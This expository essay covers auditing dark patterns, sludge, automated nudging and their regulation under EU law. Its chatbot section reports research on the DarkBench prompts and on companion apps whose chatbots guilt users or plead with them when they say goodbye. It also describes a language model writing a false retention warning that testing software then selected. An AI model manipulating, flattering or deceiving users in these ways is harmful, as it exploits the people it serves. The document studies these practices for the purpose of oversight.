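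3. Do the same for joining, and compare the two. Joining takes one click and leaving takes six screens, which is a reason to ask the firm for an explanation.
4. Obtain the firm's experiment records. These show which versions it tried, what it measured and why it kept the one it did.
5. Compare the outcomes for different groups, such as older and younger people, or phone and computer users.
6. Ask users later whether they got what they wanted. Someone who chose to pause her subscription may be content that day and annoyed two months later, when the charges start again.

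As with the streaming service's test, an inspector can't tell from the firm's records whether people wanted the result. Busch and Fletcher therefore suggest giving users a short survey right after they choose, to find out whether they understood the options and are happy with their choice.

Outsiders can record a service's screens and compare the process of joining with that of leaving. An authority could do this for many firms and then demand records only from the worst. But the results depend on who does the audit. When Mills and colleagues audited several large online services by using them as ordinary customers would, two reports on the same service sometimes disagreed. A checklist makes results easier to compare, and the Behavioural Insights Team used one for gambling sites, but an auditor with a checklist may overlook a trick that isn't on it. The CMA has suggested recruiting consumers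 as digital "mystery shoppers". They would have a typical user's experience, but like other users they would fail to notice some of the designs that influence them.

### What governments found when they audited themselves

Governments have run many audits of this kind, mostly on their own services. These "sludge audits" look for needless friction. The Australian state of New South Wales has run more than 110, about 30 of them on regulation, according to the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*. Teams record the time, cost and effort at each point of a service and then redesign the worst parts.

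Heritage NSW, the agency that protects historic places in New South Wales, first audited how it advises local councils on development applications. It then automated part of the work, which cut processing time by 41 hours and freed two staff members. In a later audit, one of its employees tried to nominate an item for the state's heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate.

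Ten other teams audited their complaints processes at the same time. Waiting was a problem in almost all of them, and the same stage took much longer in some teams than in others, so slow teams could learn from fast ones. The officials also found that agencies sometimes make forms difficult to keep out ineligible people. This doesn't necessarily keep them out, and it makes applying harder for everyone.

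Another 16 governments from 14 countries tried the method in a programme run by the OECD and New South Wales. The OECD's *Reducing frictions in public services* describes one team's study of people trying to recover an online account. The service told them to expect a 48-hour wait, so some gave up, although the real wait was under 30 minutes. No one profited from this mistake, and people who had given up were unlikely to discover it.

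Some added friction helps users. Applicants for teacher accreditation in New South Wales often made the same error, so the authority added a question to the form. This saved applicants more than a day, according to the NSW Government's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services*. An auditor who only counted questions would have rated the new form as worse.

These results come from agencies that volunteered and from the officials who promote the method. They mostly concern time saved, without a comparison group. They show that ordinary staff can find friction when their managers want to remove it. A firm with a retention target earns money from friction, so an inspector can't expect the same cooperation.

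### How many people gave up?

In an invented example, a fitness app charges $10 a month and the firm tests two ways to cancel. It sends 10,000 users who click "cancel" to a single page and another 10,000 through eight screens. With the single page, 90 percent finish cancelling, so 1,000 people stay. With eight screens, 60 percent finish, so 4,000 stay.

The longer cancellation process keeps 3,000 more subscribers. The firm will say they changed their minds, and a consumer group will say they gave up. To find out, an inspector asks the subscribers who stayed, in a survey, whether they still wanted to leave when they stopped trying to cancel.

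In the single-page group, 20 percent, or 200 people, say yes. They may have given up for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. If the share in the eight-screen group is *s*, the longer process has made 4,000 × *s* − 200 more people give up. Assume that each of them pays $30 for three more months before getting out.

| Share of the 4,000 who still wanted to leave | People who gave up | More than with the single page | Unwanted charges |
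|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0 | $0 |
| 20% | 800 | 600 | $18,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,800 | $54,000 |
| 80% | 3,200 | 3,000 | $90,000 |

The same test result could therefore mean no unwanted charges or $90,000 of them. At 80 percent, the extra screens have persuaded nobody, because 800 people stay willingly, the same number as with the single page.

The 50 percent case is harder to judge. Compared with the single page, 1,200 more people stay and are glad they did, while 1,800 more pay for something they don't want. Ruth and Daniel would disagree about this too, but an inspector could ask the firm to test a single page that includes its best discount offer. If most of the 1,200 still stayed, the firm would have no good reason to keep the other seven screens.

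If the longer process takes everyone two extra minutes, 10,000 people also lose about 333 hours, even if nobody gives up. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $5,000.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the survey. If the inspector picks 400 of the 4,000 at random, nearly all of them answer, and half say they wanted to leave, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which puts the unwanted charges between $48,000 and $60,000. If only a third answer, the result could be far off, because angry people may be more likely to reply and people who have forgotten the subscription may not reply at all. The inspector can check the result against the firm's records, which show how many of the 4,000 came back to cancel within a month and how many never opened the app again while paying for it.

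Averages can also hide a group that does much worse. Suppose 1,000 of the people who face eight screens are over 70, and only 300 of them manage to cancel. The overall cancellation rate is still 60 percent if 63 percent of the others succeed. Evidence on who is most at risk is mixed. In contrast to Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding about education, a study cited by Busch and Fletcher found that people in all groups were susceptible, and it found only weak evidence that the usual indicators of vulnerability make a difference. An inspector should therefore measure which groups are most at risk on each service.

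### What crawlers and language models can detect

Nobody can audit every website by hand, so researchers are building software to do part of the work. They usually report its precision, which is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall, which is the share of the actual dark patterns that it finds.

*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a crawler that detects dark patterns with 91 percent precision and 88 percent recall. It sometimes flagged pop-ups that were pushy but legitimate, and it missed tricks several clicks into a site. This is a serious gap because cancellation screens are usually that deep.

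A language model that operates a browser can go further. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, sent an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. Californians have a right to see the data these companies hold on them, and the agent went through the process of asking for it, stopping before it submitted a request. The researchers compared its findings with human judgements on 100 of the sites:

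| Dark pattern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 95% | 91% |
| Distracting visual elements | 84% | 100% |
| Conflicting information | 96% | 71% |
| Hidden information | 85% | 41% |
| All eight patterns tested | 88% | 74% |

The agent did well when the problem was visible on one screen, but worse when it had to open collapsed sections or remember information from an earlier page.

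These figures probably overstate the agent's performance a little. The researchers based the examples in the agent's instructions partly on the same 100 sites. They also left out sites where the agent didn't finish, and it finished only 81 percent overall. About half of the failures came from technical crashes or from security checks that block automated visitors. Newer models may read pages better, but they won't prevent these failures by themselves. A firm could also avoid inspection by blocking the inspector's software, so an authority would need the power to demand access.

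False alarms make up a larger share of the agent's warnings where dark patterns are rarer. The results imply that the agent wrongly reported a pattern in about 6 percent of the cases where people had found none. Suppose an authority checks 1,000 shops for one pattern, and 100 of them use it. The agent would correctly flag 74 of those and wrongly flag 54 of the other 900, so about four in ten of its warnings would be false.

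Another test, *DECEPTICON* (2025), found that language models detected a dark pattern at some point in at least 63 percent of the tasks that contained one. Their accuracy at each step ranged from 32 to 71 percent, depending on the model.

People find this difficult too. Sun and colleagues measured agreement between two judges on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. The judges scored 52 on their first 20 sites and, after discussing their disagreements, 74 on the next 20. Such disagreements also affect software trained or tested on these judgements.

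None of these tools can show whether a user wanted to cancel. They are most useful for choosing which firms to investigate, as when the CMA's shopping agents led it to StubHub.

### Checking designs before or after launch

Authorities can inspect a design before it reaches users (*ex ante*) or act on evidence of harm afterwards (*ex post*). Mills reports that both the CMA and the FTC have argued for more power to act beforehand. The FTC's reason is that many people don't realise a design has manipulated them, and some who do are too embarrassed to complain. By the time there are enough complaints to act on, many more people have lost money.

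However, a regulator could not approve every design in advance. Busch and Fletcher quote Google as saying that it runs "hundreds of thousands" of tests and experiments on its search service. Even a fast approval process would delay thousands of harmless improvements.

It would be better for large firms to test important designs before launch and keep the results for inspection. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to keep records of the tests they use to assess systemic risks. Busch and Fletcher would also let authorities and courts demand past test data from other firms and, where proportionate, order new tests.

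The number of audits should depend on the market. As Mills notes, a financial regulator may supervise only a few retail banks, while a competition authority deals with thousands of online traders and might audit only the most influential. He considers annual audits, audits after major design changes, and periodic inspections that end in a simple public rating, like those for restaurants. Annual audits would waste money on a firm that hasn't changed anything.

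Private auditors could do some of this work, but most firms with the right skills also sell design advice. Mills worries that they would exaggerate problems to win more business. If companies choose their own auditors, there is at least as great a danger that auditors will understate problems, because a strict one may not get hired again. India's self-audits, which involved no outside auditor, had poor results. It would be safer for the authority to choose the auditor and bill the company.

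### Who should have to prove what?

Authorities would rarely win a case if they had to prove what every user wanted, but requiring firms to prove that every button is harmless would take up most of their time.

Busch and Fletcher support the EU's approach of not requiring proof of intent, but recognise that it could burden every business with a duty to make its designs fair. They would therefore expect extensive testing only from the largest firms, and give all firms specific rules on predictably harmful designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. For less obvious cases, they would keep the existing standard of professional diligence, which requires firms to avoid harm they could reasonably foresee.

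The proposed Digital Fairness Act would only partly ease the authority's task. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the Act's digital chapter would automatically count as unfair. But to establish a breach of the chapter's general ban on manipulative interfaces, an authority would still have to show the design's likely effect.

One solution is to divide the burden of proof. For the fitness app, the authority would show that leaving takes far more effort than joining and that the longer process keeps 3,000 more customers. The firm would then have to show that these customers wanted to stay. If it had never asked them, the authority could assume that all 3,000 had given up trying to leave and order $90,000 in refunds. A survey costs much less, so the firm would have a good reason to run one.

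The authority should write the survey question, because the firm might otherwise ask people whether they enjoy the app. It should also be able to order a test, or firms could protect themselves by not running any. Courts will probably want the authority to prove harm before it imposes fines, as opposed to refunds. Small shops rarely have test records, so they should also be exempt from the presumption. An inspector can check whether a shop's countdown is real by waiting for it to end.

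## Who answers for nudges that software designs?

When software writes versions of a screen, tests them on users and keeps the one that performs best, the firm's records may show the test result but no reason for the design. An inspector who asks the firm why it chose that screen assumes that somebody chose it.

### How a false warning can win a test

The software runs what amounts to an A/B test without an analyst. It generates variants of a design, shows them to different users while measuring something such as clicks or retention, then builds on whichever variant scored best and repeats the process.

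Suppose the streaming service uses such software for the last message that departing subscribers see. Each month 20,000 people click "cancel", and the software tries 40 messages on 500 people each. Three of them perform like this:

| Message | Stayed that day | Still subscribed and watching a month later |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to cancel?" | 20% | 17% |
| "If you leave now, you will lose your saved series." | 29% | 15% |
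| "You can pause for two months instead." | 25% | 21% |

The second message is false, because the service keeps saved series for a year. A language model wrote it as one of 40 reasons to stay, and perhaps nobody at the firm has read it. The software didn't check whether the reasons were true. Luck can't easily explain the 29 percent result. If all 40 messages really kept 20 percent of people, the best would typically reach about 24 percent by chance.

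The firm set the software to maximise the number of people who stayed that day, so it selected the false warning. It would have selected the offer to pause if the measure had been how many were still watching a month later. The manager who picked the measure never saw the message but had more influence on it than any designer.

### Why consent doesn't settle the matter

Yeung's argument about hypernudges is largely a reply to a defence that firms might offer, that users agreed to personalised software when they signed up. She treats a hypernudge as a form of control that gathers information, sets a standard and changes people's behaviour to meet it. The software can change the standard as it runs, using trends across all users as well as one person's behaviour.

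Data protection law relies heavily on telling people how a firm will use their data and asking them to agree. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year. A notice complete enough to tell readers what they need to know would overwhelm most of them.

Firms also can't describe uses they haven't thought of. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people, and claimed that the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung doubts that Facebook had such an experiment in mind when it wrote the terms. Software that invents designs makes this problem worse. The streaming service couldn't have told people in January about a message that its software first wrote in March.

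Yeung adds that agreeing to the use of one's data isn't the same as agreeing to be deceived. She imagines a social network that uses its feed to influence an election. Users wouldn't have agreed to this by accepting a notice that the feed serves the company's commercial success. A notice that it favours the company's preferred candidates might be enough, but few people would read it.

Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but she bases this mostly on how they work, not on measurements. Her point about consent doesn't depend on their power, because even if the false warning had kept only one extra subscriber, that person wouldn't have agreed to it.

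### Five decisions that people still make

In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills and Sætra (2022) ask who is responsible when software takes over the designer's job. They describe a choice architect as someone who selects which option to steer people towards and which nudge to use, based on what she expects to work. This kind of selection is easy to automate. They left the invention of new nudges to people, but language models can now write the variants too.

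They illustrate the change with a restaurant menu:

1. A manager arranges a printed menu so that customers order more profitable dishes.
2. The restaurant moves to an app, which switches from the manager's daytime menu to her evening menu at 5 p.m.
3. The app uses machine learning on each customer's data to compose a personal menu that maximises long-term profit.

The manager is as responsible for the second menu as for the first. With the third, nobody at the restaurant or the software company can explain why a customer saw a particular menu. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" here, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could not predict or fully control.

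Mills and Sætra reject this. Nudging was nearly always indirect, they point out, since a poster goes on influencing people after its designer has gone home. Complex software hides the people involved behind a "veil of complexity", but people still:

- program the system
- decide where and when to use it
- tell it what to maximise
- decide which parts of the design it may change
- shape the data it learns from

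This is a convincing reply to a firm that blames its algorithm, but it's less help in deciding who at that firm, or at another, should be held responsible. At the streaming service, an outside supplier may have programmed and trained the software. A manager chose the retention target, and an engineer allowed the software to write factual claims as well as change colours. Each of them could say that the false warning wouldn't have appeared without the other two.

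The law can spare customers the dispute over who is at fault by holding the streaming service responsible for whatever appears on its screens, as California's privacy agency did with Honda over its cookie tool. The service can then try to recover its losses from the supplier. Within the firm, the best safeguard is probably to limit what the software may change on its own. The service could let the software rearrange buttons but require an employee to approve any statement about what happens after cancellation.

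Mills and Sætra also doubt that automated nudging always counts as nudging. A nudge is supposed to leave people free to ignore it, but software that detects a refusal can immediately try something else, so someone might turn down every nudge and still never get away from nudging. They suggest the term "nudgewashing" for coercion that a firm excuses by saying people could always have refused.

### A deliberate goal and an unplanned design

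The objection that nobody can nudge a nudger assumes that people create nudges deliberately. That is only partly true of the false warning. The manager chose the goal of keeping as many subscribers as possible, but she didn't choose a design that would deceive them.

The manager still bears some blame. Anyone who has worked on subscriptions could guess that frightening people is one way to stop them leaving. Mills and Sætra ask practitioners whether they could predict and explain how the system will nudge a randomly chosen person. She couldn't, and she used the software anyway, which is closer to carelessness than to fraud.

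Her position changes once somebody complains. Suppose that in April a subscriber tells the firm her series were still there after she cancelled. If the firm reads the complaint and keeps the design because it performs well, it has now chosen the design as well as the goal.

Oversight can apply at each of these points. An authority can ask why the firm picked that target, what limits it set on the software, and how quickly it removed the warning after the complaint. A law that punished only intended deception would not cover most of these decisions, and would give firms a reason not to check the screens their software produces.

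### What researchers have measured in chatbots

A chatbot's nudges are in its replies, and nobody approves each reply before the user sees it. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that test for six kinds of behaviour. These include favouring the developer's own products, encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewriting it. They ran the prompts on 14 models from five companies and used language models to judge the replies.

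On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48 percent of replies, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent. Sneaking was the most common form, at 79 percent, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the least common, at 13 percent.

The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out manipulative behaviour, so these figures don't mean that half of all chatbot replies are manipulative. The sneaking rate may also include summaries that are just poor. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the chatbots that people use in late 2026.

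*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) covers a practice closer to the cancellation screens. The study examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In about four in ten, the chatbot answered with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye.

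The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times, though the starting point was presumably low, since most people stop writing once they have said goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to leave the app for good. A company that measures the length of each conversation would see the increase at once but any loss of users only months later, as with the streaming service's two measures.

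An outsider can't tell from the replies what produced them. A developer may have instructed the chatbot to plead, training on engagement may have rewarded pleading, or the chatbot may have learned it from the many reluctant goodbyes in human writing. One of the six apps showed none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

### Laws that look at effects

A law that depends on intention will be hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether a developer intended the pleading. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem. Its preamble describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". The proposed Digital Fairness Act goes a little further, since a likely effect would be enough.

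Purpose can still matter for the penalty. Under the GDPR, for example, an authority setting a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

Automated testing makes the effects of nudges easier to prove. The streaming service's software recorded that 29 percent of people stayed after the false warning and 20 percent after a plain question. An authority that obtains these records doesn't need to run its own experiment.

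### The AI Act's ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems outright. Four conditions must all hold:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
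4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. One example of how the conditions work is a companion app whose chatbot has learned to plead with users who try to leave.

The first is easy to meet and covers both the company that develops the chatbot and a business that uses it. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes an exception for research and testing before release, which doesn't extend to real-world testing. The developer could therefore study pleading on simulated users but couldn't rely on the exception for a trial on its customers.

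The word "purposefully" makes the second condition awkward. If it referred to the developer's purpose, a chatbot that taught itself to plead would escape the ban, and the words "or the effect" in the third condition would make little difference in such cases. The Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly, so that the ban can also cover a system that learns manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But its guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, and a court could prefer the narrower reading.

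To test the third condition, an authority could compare how long people stay after a chatbot's pleading farewell and after a neutral one. The company would probably reply that feeling guilty doesn't stop anyone from making an informed decision. The Commission accepts that ordinary persuasion is lawful, but where it ends is unclear. A chatbot that falsely claimed it would suffer when the user left would be a much easier case than one that said "Going already?"

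The fourth condition excludes most everyday dark patterns. Ten more minutes of chat or one unwanted $10 charge isn't a significant harm, so the Act almost certainly doesn't prohibit the streaming service's false warning. Consumer law already prohibits misleading statements without requiring significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, though, harm can build up over time. The case of a lonely teenager who loses sleep every night because a chatbot keeps her talking may well meet the condition, but proving that the chatbot was the cause would take medical evidence as well as test records.

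The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority seems to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) so far. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, but under the GDPR. It did so mainly because the company lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks, which is much easier to prove than that software distorted someone's decision.

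### When software does the shopping

AI agents that buy things for people create a different problem, because the software that steers the choice also makes it. Simple versions have existed for years. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* mentions devices that automatically reorder printer ink.

The legal scholar Christoph Busch, who co-wrote the ten principles for harmful design, argued in 2025 that the Digital Fairness Act had to cover AI shopping agents. In *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, Tamim (2025) summarises Busch's warning that an act written only for human shoppers could be out of date as soon as it took effect. The Commission's proposal covers shopping agents. Busch welcomes this in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) and says that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates them.

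Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, sets out the rules. They apply to any trader that offers consumers software able to conclude contracts without human intervention, whether it is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. Financial services are exempt. When consumers first use the agent, they must choose one of three settings:

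- They confirm every purchase.
- They confirm only purchases that meet criteria they set, such as those above a certain price.
- The agent buys without asking.

Consumers can change the setting at any time. If they have to confirm a purchase, the agent must first show them the key information about it. They keep their legal rights even if they let the agent buy without asking.

The strictest rule concerns conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 concludes that only agents without such conflicts could act fully on their own.

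Suppose Nora lets an agent buy her groceries and household goods without asking. It makes 30 purchases a month, and its provider earns a commission on 24 of them. Under the proposal, the agent would have to interrupt her 24 times a month. An agent that charges her a monthly fee and takes no commissions wouldn't have to interrupt her. Some providers might give up commissions for that reason, which would remove the conflict of interest rather than only disclose it.

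Other providers will keep the commissions and make confirming as easy as possible. By the tenth request Nora will probably tap "yes" without reading, as people do with cookie banners, and the experiments on disclosed defaults suggest that knowing about the commission won't protect her much. The confirmation screen would show her the detergent the agent picked, but not necessarily the cheaper one it passed over. The first screen, with its three settings, is also choice architecture. It helps that Nora has to make an active choice, but the provider still decides the order and wording of the options. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when agents are involved.

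Sellers can nudge the agent too. AI agents followed defaults and social-influence nudges in a simulated grocery shop that Halimeh and colleagues built. A real shop could preselect an expensive delivery option that Nora's agent tends to accept, and Nora would pay for it without seeing the page. A ban on deceiving "consumers", read literally, might not cover a page that deceives only software.

A court could close this gap by treating the agent's actions as Nora's own decisions. According to Legal 500, the proposal rests on the idea that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. A US appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems,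 at least for the purposes of a federal computer misuse law. If the agent's visit to a shop counts as Nora's visit, there is a good argument that a shop that tricks the agent has tricked her.

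## Who oversees governments and regulators?

Governments both use and regulate nudges. *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* reports that a British tax reminder comparing late payers with their peers sped up the collection of £9 million in its first 23 days. The officials who write such letters make mistakes and have career interests, as do those who regulate companies' interface designs.

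### Biases inside a regulator

Regulators often justify a rule by arguing that consumers behave irrationally. The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi object that these regulators overlook their own biases and the political pressure they face, according to Brookings' *Regulators Are People, Too* (2016). In *Nudging the Nudger*, Dudley and Xie treat this as a problem of choice architecture. An agency's mission, procedures and rewards can strengthen or weaken its regulators' biases.

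The table draws on the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behavioural Government* (2018) and Cooper and Kovacic's *Behavioral economics* (2012), which they wrote partly while working at the FTC.

| Bias | What can strengthen it | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind | Public outcry after a scandal | Expertise, and a duty to analyse costs and invite comments before making a rule |
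| Myopia: thinking too narrowly or too short-term | An agency with a single mission, or praise for quick results | Longer terms in office, and rewards for long-term results |
| Overconfidence | Little information on how past rules turned out | Reviews of old rules, and forecasts adjusted for how similar projects went |
| Confirmation bias: reading new evidence as support for an early opinion | A first briefing that argues for action | Colleagues whose job is to argue the other side |
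| Status quo bias: reluctance to change course | A long-standing policy | A duty to consider alternatives, including no rule at all |

After a chemical waste scandal at Love Canal in New York, the US Environmental Protection Agency overestimated the risk at several other polluted sites. Researchers blamed public pressure and media attention. A consumer authority could make the same mistake if a news story about one app's countdown timer led it to pursue countdowns while a less noticeable default cost people more.

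Dudley and Xie propose that agencies disclose which studies they relied on and which they didn't, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. They also want agencies to consult a wider range of experts before drafting a rule, write rules in a way that makes their effects measurable, and invite outsiders to review the rules. For example, an authority that bans preselected boxes could count how many people buy unwanted extras before the ban and again two years later. Research on biased regulators is still limited, and nobody has shown that such mild changes are enough.

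Cooper and Kovacic think firms correct their biases better than regulators do, because a firm can quickly see from its profits when it is wrong, whereas a rule's effects take years to appear. Asoni (2022), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, adds that politics may entrench biases that markets would eliminate over time. This argument works for mistakes that cost the firm money, but the streaming service's fast and accurate test feedback led it to make cancelling harder by adding a sixth screen.

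### What regulators gain from pleasing politicians

Public choice theory studies politicians and officials as people who pursue their own interests. Cooper and Kovacic use it to model a regulator who wants to do what is best for the public but depends on politicians for her budget and promotion. She chooses a weighted average of the policy she thinks best and the one that wins politicians the most support in the short run:

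policy = (*w* × best + (1 − *w*) × *p* × popular) ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *p*)

Here *w* is the weight she gives to the public's long-term interest, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the politicians' power to reward or punish her.

Suppose she has to decide what share of a consumer authority's investigators should work on quick cases that make headlines. The best share is 20 percent, but politicians want 80 percent. If *w* is 0.75 and *p* is 1, she chooses 35 percent. If the politicians' power over her then triples, she chooses 50 percent.

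A bias can have a similar effect. If the regulator wrongly believes that 32 percent is best, she chooses 44 percent with the original weights. A regulator who knows the right figure but cares more about her career, with a *w* of 0.6, also chooses 44 percent, so outsiders can't tell bias from ambition by looking at the policy. Cooper and Kovacic assume that biases push regulators towards short-term popularity, and admit that this risks making their argument circular.

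Regulators may also come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, which economists call capture. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, cites a study of 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent more than 57 percent of the nearly 1,700 public comments on these rules, and public interest groups sent 6 percent. Only the business comments influenced the final rules. The figures are old, and businesses may simply know more about what a rule will cost. Still, the study suggests that public comment is an imperfect remedy for bias. It makes it harder for an agency to regulate in a panic, but it also gives well-organised companies more influence.

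*Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* suggests that nudges appeal to politicians because they are cheap, usually need no new legislation and often go unnoticed. A politician seeking re-election might prefer nudges that exploit people's biases over ones that make them think. These are hypotheses about incentives, not findings about particular governments. Thaler and Sunstein answer that the freedom to opt out protects people from bad officials, but this freedom protects them less when the nudge is a default that most people never change.

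An agency's structure can affect its policies. In *Utilizing Behavioral Insights*, Smith compares the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with Britain's Behavioural Insights Team and attributes differences in their policies partly to the institutions they work in.

### Can a government nudge without imposing its will?

Even a well-meaning government could have too much power over its citizens. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) uses the term "alien control" for someone's power to influence your life when you don't control that power. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which uncontrolled power over you makes you unfree even if nobody uses it, but interference that you control does not. For example, if a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard and can get it back at 24 hours' notice, his partner limits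 his choices, but he controls that interference.

On this view, it isn't enough to say that people can opt out of a nudge. The critics' argument runs:

1. The power to nudge lets officials influence citizens' lives.
2. Unless citizens control that power, directly or indirectly, it is alien control.
3. Citizens can control it only if it is transparent enough.
4. Nudges, by their nature, can't be transparent enough.
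5. The power to nudge is therefore alien control.

Schmidt rejects step 4. Some critics say nudges stop working once people know about them. He replies that the evidence suggests otherwise, which is consistent with the experiments on disclosed defaults. He adds that a democracy should accept some loss of effectiveness anyway.

Other critics say that people would have to recognise every nudge as they met it. Schmidt adopts Bovens's standard, under which a watchful person needs only to be able to find out what kinds of nudge the government uses and then identify particular cases. People accept this standard for other policies. Few people can list the safety rules that shaped their car or explain how EU farm policy affects the price of vegetables, and these policies are harder to understand than a switch to opt-out organ donation.

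Citizens also need some control over the nudges they can see. Schmidt suggests this control can come from elections, from courts and other bodies that limit the government, and from public interest groups that challenge it. Individuals don't have to take part all the time, as long as they can step in when the government goes in the wrong direction. Schmidt adds that nudges are often local, so a school's student representatives or a hospital's ethics board can help control them.

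Schmidt then argues that worries about power are a reason for more public nudging. Companies already nudge people, usually without openness or democratic control. A government can contain that power by replacing private nudges, as when health warnings replace branding on cigarette packets. It can also regulate them, for instance by requiring strict privacy settings as the default, or counteract them with traffic-light labels on unhealthy food. Sometimes the threat of regulation is enough. He expects people to have better outcomes and be less subject to others' uncontrolled will as a result.

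Schmidt shows that public nudging could meet his conditions, which leaves open whether a given government's nudging does. Some of his examples also don't require the government to nudge anyone. Requiring Facebook to change its default settings, for example, is ordinary regulation of a company. His argument therefore supports overseeing firms more strongly than it supports new nudges by the state.

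### Can voters control thousands of small decisions?

Suppose a government has 1,500 online forms, each with 20 choices about order, wording or defaults. A voter who spent one minute on each of these 30,000 choices would need 500 hours, and she would have only one vote to express her opinion of them all, along with her views on taxes and schools.

Schmidt would reply that other people can watch on her behalf, but that only works if somebody notices the problem. For example, the tax authority's website might preselect "Put my refund towards next year's tax." If a million people are due £100 each, and 40,000 of them would prefer the money now but miss the box, the government keeps £4 million of their money for another year. None of them has lost enough to sue, and the issue is too small to decide an election.

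Voters may also be poor judges of nudging methods. *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* cites research that found people object more to a nudge if they oppose its goal or dislike the politicians behind it. Schmidt cites evidence that supporters of all parties disapprove most strongly of nudges that violate widely shared standards. Both findings could be true if voters punish nudges that clearly violate those standards but excuse questionable ones from politicians they support.

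Sampling would give voters more control. If an auditor checked 300 of the 30,000 decisions at random and found that 15 misled people, the share across the government would probably be between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. The audit would have only a 1 percent chance of including the tax refund box, but voters could hold ministers responsible for the overall share.

### Adverts that only some people see

In 2015 the UK government put fake celebrity profiles on the dating app Tinder to encourage users to register as organ donors. Laux (2021) reports in *Should we worry about the government nudging us with personalised advertising?* that registrations almost doubled. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, also targeted fire safety adverts at people who had recently bought candles online. Researchers at the Scottish Centre for Crime and Justice Research call this approach "influence government".

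Both campaigns had good aims, but targeting makes Schmidt's standard of transparency hard to meet. Laux points out that anyone who walks past a billboard can see it, whereas only the chosen audience sees a targeted advert. The candle buyer's neighbour can't object to an advert he never sees. A ministry could target people who have searched for information on welfare benefits with adverts that discourage them from applying, and opposition politicians might never find out.

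Consumer law doesn't cover government messages to potential organ donors, because they aren't commercial communications. Laux wants courts to judge companies' targeted adverts more strictly, by assuming that people will behave as the targeting predicts and not as rational "average consumers", but this wouldn't cover government messages either. The proposed Digital Fairness Act has the same gap. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that its limits on advertising based on profiling apply to traders.

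Other laws cover part of the problem. EU data protection law applies to public bodies, although member states can exempt them from fines. The Digital Services Act treats paid non-commercial messages as advertisements, so the largest platforms must include government campaigns in their public archives, along with the main targeting criteria. This lets people see adverts that weren't aimed at them. The Act doesn't apply in the UK, where both campaigns ran.

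Laux also warns that governments could lose public trust if their messages remind people of bad experiences with online advertising.

### What can hold a government to account

The easiest check would be for the government to publish each important nudge with its purpose, target group and test results. This is harder to ensure when a private company designs the nudge. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, for example, now belongs to a charity, Nesta. Schmidt cites its earlier part-privatisation as raising questions about democratic control.

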